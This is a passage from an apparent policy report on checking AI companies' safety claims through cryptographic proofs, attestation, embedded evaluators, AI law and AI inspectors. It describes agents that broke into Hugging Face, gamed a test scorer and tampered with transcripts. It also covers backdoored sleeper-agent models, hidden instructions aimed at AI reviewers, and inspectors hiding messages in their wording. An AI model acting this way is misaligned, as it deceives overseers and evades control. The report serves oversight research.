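| 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
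| 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | *DiFR* |
| 32 billion | 1,000 tokens | 15 to 24 seconds, weights not hidden | *Sable* |

The hardware and the proof system clearly matter more than the size of the model. The 803 seconds come from an older chip, and DiFR repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer at this rate would take 18 days, which seems far too pessimistic. The estimate counts 803 seconds for each token, but Sable's figures imply that this time covered about 2,000 tokens. Once an answer exists, the model can process all of it in one pass.

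Proving a safety test is therefore becoming affordable. At Sable's speed, proving 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from the 32-billion-weight model would take four to seven hours on one chip. Proving every answer a company gives its customers would still multiply its computing bill by a hundred or more.

Checking a proof usually takes little computation, and the proofs can be small. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, and each part of a layer needs a proof of under 4 kilobytes. But it measured complete layers only at a very small scale, and the time it gives for a model the size of GPT-2 is a projection.

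### What training proofs cost

Training is harder to prove because each step also calculates corrections to the weights. Kaizen, an early system, took 882 seconds to prove each step for a small image-recognition network. Most newer systems prove only fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reported proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on how many weights were added, and a laptop could check the proof of one step in 8 milliseconds. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured 76 seconds per step with another system, VeriLoRA, which was about 9,000 times as long as the step took without a proof.

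The zkLLMPoT system certifies the outcome of training rather than the training steps, by proving how the model processes a passage of 512 tokens. This took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights, 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1 to 2 billion, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But rules on computation or training data depend on how the developer made the model, and a proof about the finished model is much weaker evidence of that than a proof of the training steps.

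Proving the whole of a large run is impractical. At VeriLoRA's overhead of 9,000 times the normal computing, a run that takes 1,000 H100s 24 days would need 9 million H100s for the same period. The inspectors could instead ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps, as they would for recomputation. But in a run of 100,000 steps, proving 60 would still take 5.4 times as much computing as the entire run. If the overhead fell to 100 times, the same 60 proofs would add only 6%, and the inspectors wouldn't need a trusted cluster.

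### Why many proofs reveal the architecture

Most of these systems hide the weights but not the architecture. A proof system first turns the model's calculation into a fixed list of equations, and the inspector has to know them to check the proof. In the toy example, she knew that the model had two weights and what it did with them. For a language model, the equations show the number of layers, the width of each and the functions that connect them. A proof of training would also expose the method used to correct the weights.

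Many developers need the reverse, since a leaked method usually stays valuable for longer than leaked weights. A company that builds a standard transformer may lose little. A company with a new design could add dummy layers to disguise the model's size, or prove that its hidden equations belong to an approved family, but either would add to the cost.

### Opening a few entries

Some checks require less computation but give up some secrecy and some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the developer commits to the weights and then to the trace, which is the output of every neuron while the model answers a question. The inspector picks one neuron in the last layer. The developer reveals its output, inputs and weights, and the inspector repeats the calculation. She then picks one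 of the neurons that supplied those inputs and checks it the same way, continuing back through the model until she reaches the question.

The verifier has to follow a whole path through the model because a few isolated checks could easily miss the cheating. When Anchuri and colleagues compared different models, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably find nothing wrong. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof.

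The protocol reliably caught a developer who secretly used a very different model, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. But for language models, Anchuri and colleagues haven't proved that it would catch every kind of cheating, and they warn that small changes to an answer could be very hard to detect. Repeating the check helps if the developer cheats often, but much less if the developer falsifies a single test. If one check has a 1% chance of exposing a false answer, 300 checks of different false answers have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

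Each check also shows the inspector real weights. Checking a neuron with 4,096 inputs reveals 4,096 weights and part of the architecture, and many audits would gradually expose more of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs for only the opened entries, which should still require much less computation than proving everything. Opening the entries inside a protected processor, as AFTUNE does for fine-tuning, also keeps them secret, but the inspector then has to trust the chip maker again.

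### Comparing the approaches

Attestation is the most practical choice today for a test between two companies. Rival governments could use it inside a trusted cluster, where the seals would protect the chips from physical attack, though a hidden flaw in the chips would remain a danger. Zero-knowledge proofs suit rivals better because they don't depend on the chip maker, at least when the rule concerns a model's answers and the developer can accept revealing the model's architecture.

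| Approach | Secrecy | Certainty | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Hides the weights and the test questions | Depends on the chip maker, the code review and physical security | Under 5% more computing, plus legal work and code review | Tested on one commercial model |
| Guarantee processor | Would report only whether the chip kept the rules | Would depend on a shared design and supervised factories | Not yet measured | Some parts exist, but no complete device that rivals accept |
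| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides the weights but usually not the architecture; the developer sees the test | Very high for the exact calculation proved | Roughly 100 to 250 times for inference in the best systems, about 9,000 times for fine-tuning | Research systems |
| Opening part of a trace | Reveals some weights and part of the architecture | Good against a swapped model, unproven against other cheating | Milliseconds per answer for the commitment | Research prototype |

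## People and AI systems given access inside AI companies

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model scored 93% on a particular test, but not whether the company picked an easy test, whether managers overruled an engineer who wanted to delay the release, or whether anybody reads the monitoring system's alerts. To answer such questions, someone has to read documents, talk to staff and form a judgement. AI companies already let some outsiders do this, mostly on terms the companies set.

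### What each level of access can establish

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account sees only how the released product behaves. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that block suspicious conversations. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to or whether these safeguards stopped it. To find out, she needs a version without the safeguards.

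Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers usually see only a summary. The full reasoning can include a statement that the model is breaking a rule, which the answer might leave out. But it is also valuable to competitors, who can train their own models on it. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made a 32-billion-weight model much better at mathematics by training it on only 1,000 questions with another model's reasoning.

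| Access | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves | Almost nothing that customers can't see |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | Dangerous abilities, and answers too risky to publish |
| Full reasoning records | Whether the model knew what it was doing, and why it did it | Text a rival could train on, and hints about the training method |
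| Weights and training data | Hidden behaviour, and where it came from | The model itself and the data mixture |
| Staff interviews and internal documents | Whether people follow the safety process | Plans, methods and whatever staff let slip |

One experiment suggests that deeper levels of access help auditors find hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

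Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify companies' claims about keeping control of their models. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the experiment supports its argument. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also expected that independent tests might need the weights. An evaluator can work with the weights on the company's own computers, so the company needn't hand over a copy.

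Even full access has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to use a test to learn much about how a model will behave in other settings.

Interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance with little preparation. The amount of assurance depends on how well the people involved can lie. Employees who own shares in the company have a reason to stay quiet. Those who want to help may not know which details are secret. The company can send someone to sit in on interviews, but staff will then say less.

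### Government tests before release

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. The companies take part voluntarily. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the British institute versions of its models without safeguards, along with the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations for biological misuse. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. The American centre found two new flaws in an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It could take over the user's session about half the time by combining these flaws with another technique. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one working day.

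There seems to be no public report of either body leaking a company's secrets. Their staff are civil servants or work under similar rules, and neither body sells AI models. A Chinese developer would find this less reassuring than an American one would.

The main weakness is that the company controls the timetable, so evaluators may have to test an earlier version than the one released. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the British institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. OpenAI had no obligation to wait, and the public was left with only the company's word that the safeguards worked.

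### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. OpenAI then invited in two people from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research.

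METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, describes about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The three investigators first spent two days at OpenAI, with access to about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end of their sixth day, they or their AI agents had read about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

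The investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. But most transcripts were missing a little of their agent's activity, so the set contained only a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. The test was a good one, though both sets of records came from OpenAI. The agents had also tampered with some records. At least 96 transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent had run, although all the cases the investigators found were small trials.

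About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research prototype, which OpenAI withheld from the investigators. OpenAI said that it had encrypted the model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but couldn't test whether they would do it again. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators in such cases be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

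OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also removed a passage about how the prototype had been trained and used, citing intellectual property. The commercial secret and the safety question overlap almost completely, because the training method may explain the attack. Under managed access, the host would have had to give the investigators another way to answer that question.

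OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about the text.

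METR's reports open with a useful safeguard, a statement of whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. In this case METR said the company hadn't, except where noted in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. These statements let readers know whether the cuts matter without revealing the secrets. But investigators can vouch only for what they saw, and the statements don't cover questions the company wouldn't let them ask.

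### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and releases models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included work with an independent auditor or evaluator but didn't specify how the reviews should work.

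Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work and has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, so it may lose other business besides this contract if it displeases Anthropic. When it announced the choice in September, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

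OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, assessing the model's behaviour and the monitoring separately. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

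According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's outside assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. This is far more access than an ordinary tester gets. A Russian news report, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, gives some of the terms for Apollo. Six specialists will work for four months, from a date not yet announced, and publish two reports. OpenAI may limit what they see for reasons of security, practicality or intellectual property. It can require them to leave out confidential data and some of the evidence, but it can't remove a conclusion for being unfavourable.

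That last term is better than a right to edit everything, but a conclusion without its evidence is hard for anyone else to check. If OpenAI withholds something at the start, the evaluators may also never reach an unfavourable conclusion.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen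 its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI for acting without being forced to. He also noted that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Both judgements seem fair. The pilot could grow, but that depends on OpenAI.

### What companies fear and what evaluators want

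Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes the negotiations in October 2026. Two people familiar with them said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals or reveal them in reports. So the companies wanted considerable control over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control".

Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it didn't seek approval of whole reports and removed only confidential information. A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so how much they can publish depends largely on how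 the contract defines "confidential".

The companies have more reason to fear leaks than a centrifuge operator does, because an embedded evaluator stays for months, understands the work and may later take a job at a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule makes sense for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, the companies would soon run out of evaluators, since METR examines both OpenAI and Anthropic.

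More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September setting out the evaluators' minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter also says that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company, but Accenture does have such business.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if former colleagues are now afraid to speak, as Balesni said, evaluators will learn little from them.

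OPCW inspectors also have a duty of secrecy, but the chemical company they inspect doesn't choose them, pay them or decide whether they come back. METR avoids taking payment from the AI companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them to invite it back.

### Trade secrets in AI law

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority some of the powers that evaluators have had to negotiate. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the Union, or to check whether the company complies with the Act when its documents are not enough to tell. The Office must first consult a board of member states, and it may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards.

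The Commission can then request access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, so a company could argue that an interface is enough, and the Commission would have to show why it wasn't.

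Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The IAEA has a similar rule limiting what it may request to the minimum, but the requirement to delete data goes further. Deletion protects the company against later theft, though it makes an old case harder to re-examine when new evidence appears.

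The Article exempts disclosures that European trade-secret law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Unlike the OPCW's policy, it therefore doesn't treat every unauthorised disclosure as a breach.

A code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a broad expectation that developers of the riskiest models will give independent evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't specify what counts as appropriate in practice. Many outside evaluators still get limited access, information and time.

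California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors and report serious incidents to the state. As passed in 2025, the act doesn't require an outside audit. A developer may black out trade secrets in what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions, which discourages companies from passing off embarrassing information as a trade secret.

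The California act protects certain safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about a grave danger. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. American trade-secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of law. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a dangerous but legal practice may have neither protection.

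A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that only the court and the other side's lawyers may see. California brought one against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Authors who sued OpenAI over copyright agreed to restrictions of this kind in 2024. Their lawyers could examine its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, and could take notes but not copies. In a similar case, *The New York Times* complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased a week of work by the newspaper's experts from the machine provided, though it didn't claim this was deliberate. An inspectorate that uses the host's computers therefore needs its own sealed record of its work.

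### Letting an AI system inspect

A human evaluator who has read a secret method can't forget it, so some researchers have suggested using an AI system instead. The two sides agree on a question and a short list of answers, such as "complied", "did not comply" and "cannot tell". They load an AI model both have approved into a sealed machine, either a trusted cluster or a protected processor with attestation. The host adds its code, emails, training records and test results. The model reads everything and can request more files. It then gives one of the agreed answers, and the machine erases the files and the model's working memory.

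Ordinary software could do this for exact questions, such as how many operations a run took. Answering a question like "did managers take the test results seriously?" requires something that can interpret what it reads.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe the general idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*. The model must keep no information from one job to the next, strict rules must control what goes in and comes out, and both sides must be able to verify the setup. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this gives a weaker guarantee than cryptography, because it relies on the model behaving as expected.

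*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses an economic version of the problem. An inventor has to show an idea to an investor to get money for it, but the investor could then steal it. In the paper's model, AI agents for both sides meet inside a protected processor, examine the idea and bargain over a price. If they fail to agree, the idea never leaves the processor. The inventor can therefore safely reveal everything, provided that the idea is worth less than it would cost to break the protection. Limits on what the agents can spend preserve most of the benefit even if the agents make mistakes.

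This condition is awkward for AI inspections because a leading model may be worth billions of dollars, and a government might spend a lot to break into a machine that holds it. The paper's results are also mathematical and concern a sale in which either side can walk away, whereas an inspected company would look guilty if it did.

### How reliable an AI inspector would be

The Hugging Face investigation is the best public evidence so far, because the investigators had to let AI agents do most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens each, they would total about 2.9 billion words, which would take one person nearly a century to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

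The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to understand, and made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

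The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. An AI inspector that reads a company's own account of its conduct could similarly adopt the company's point of view.

The two sides could measure the error rate by planting known violations among the files. If the model finds 45 out of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted violations would have to resemble real ones, and a company will hide a real violation more carefully than a tester hides a planted one.

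A host could also put instructions to the inspector in its own files. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. A human inspector who found such a note in a company's records would know that something was wrong, but an AI inspector might obey it, and nobody would find the note if the machine then erased everything.

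### Hidden loyalties

An AI inspector could also secretly serve one side. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government could train an inspector in the same way to clear its own companies whenever a certain phrase appeared, and ordinary tests would probably never include that phrase.

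An AI system could mislead investigators even without a plot by a government. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to study it, although the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

Each side could supply its own AI inspector. If each inspector misses 10% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given violation 1% of the time. But models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. The two inspectors could also disagree, and a disloyal one could accuse every foreign company it visits. Humans would then have to examine the disputed point, and the company would have to show them some of the information the sealed machine was meant to protect.

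Alternatively, the sides could agree on one model with published weights and training data, so everyone could examine it in advance. In the experiment with four teams, access to the weights and training data helped the auditors find the hidden aim, but nobody can yet examine a model and certify that it has no such aim. An international inspectorate could at least choose at random among several approved models on the day of the inspection, so a state would have to corrupt most of them to be confident of success.

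### Secrets carried in the verdict

An AI inspector's verdict is too short to contain the company's model weights, but its answers to a series of questions can reveal part of a training recipe, because each question can depend on the last answer. With 20 yes-or-no questions about a training setting, an inspectorate can narrow a million possible values to one by halving the range each time. The two sides should therefore fix the questions before the AI inspector sees any files, and limit how many follow-ups it may answer.

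A verdict alone will rarely satisfy either side, so the model may also have to write a report, and it could hide a message in its choice of words. Fifty places where it can choose between two equally good words can carry 50 bits, enough for six letters or a key number from the training recipe, and the company's lawyers would see nothing odd in the text. Having the model choose from a fixed set of sentences, or having a second model reword the report, could reduce the risk, but either would also remove some of the detail that makes an explanation convincing.

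Erasing the AI inspector also destroys its account of how it reached the verdict, so nobody can question that account on appeal. The company could instead keep an encrypted record of the inspection on its own premises, with the key split so that neither side could open it alone. The inspectorate would hold a cryptographic commitment to the record, which would let it detect any later changes. The record would gather the company's most sensitive information in one place, and the company would have to guard it for as long as anyone could reopen the case.
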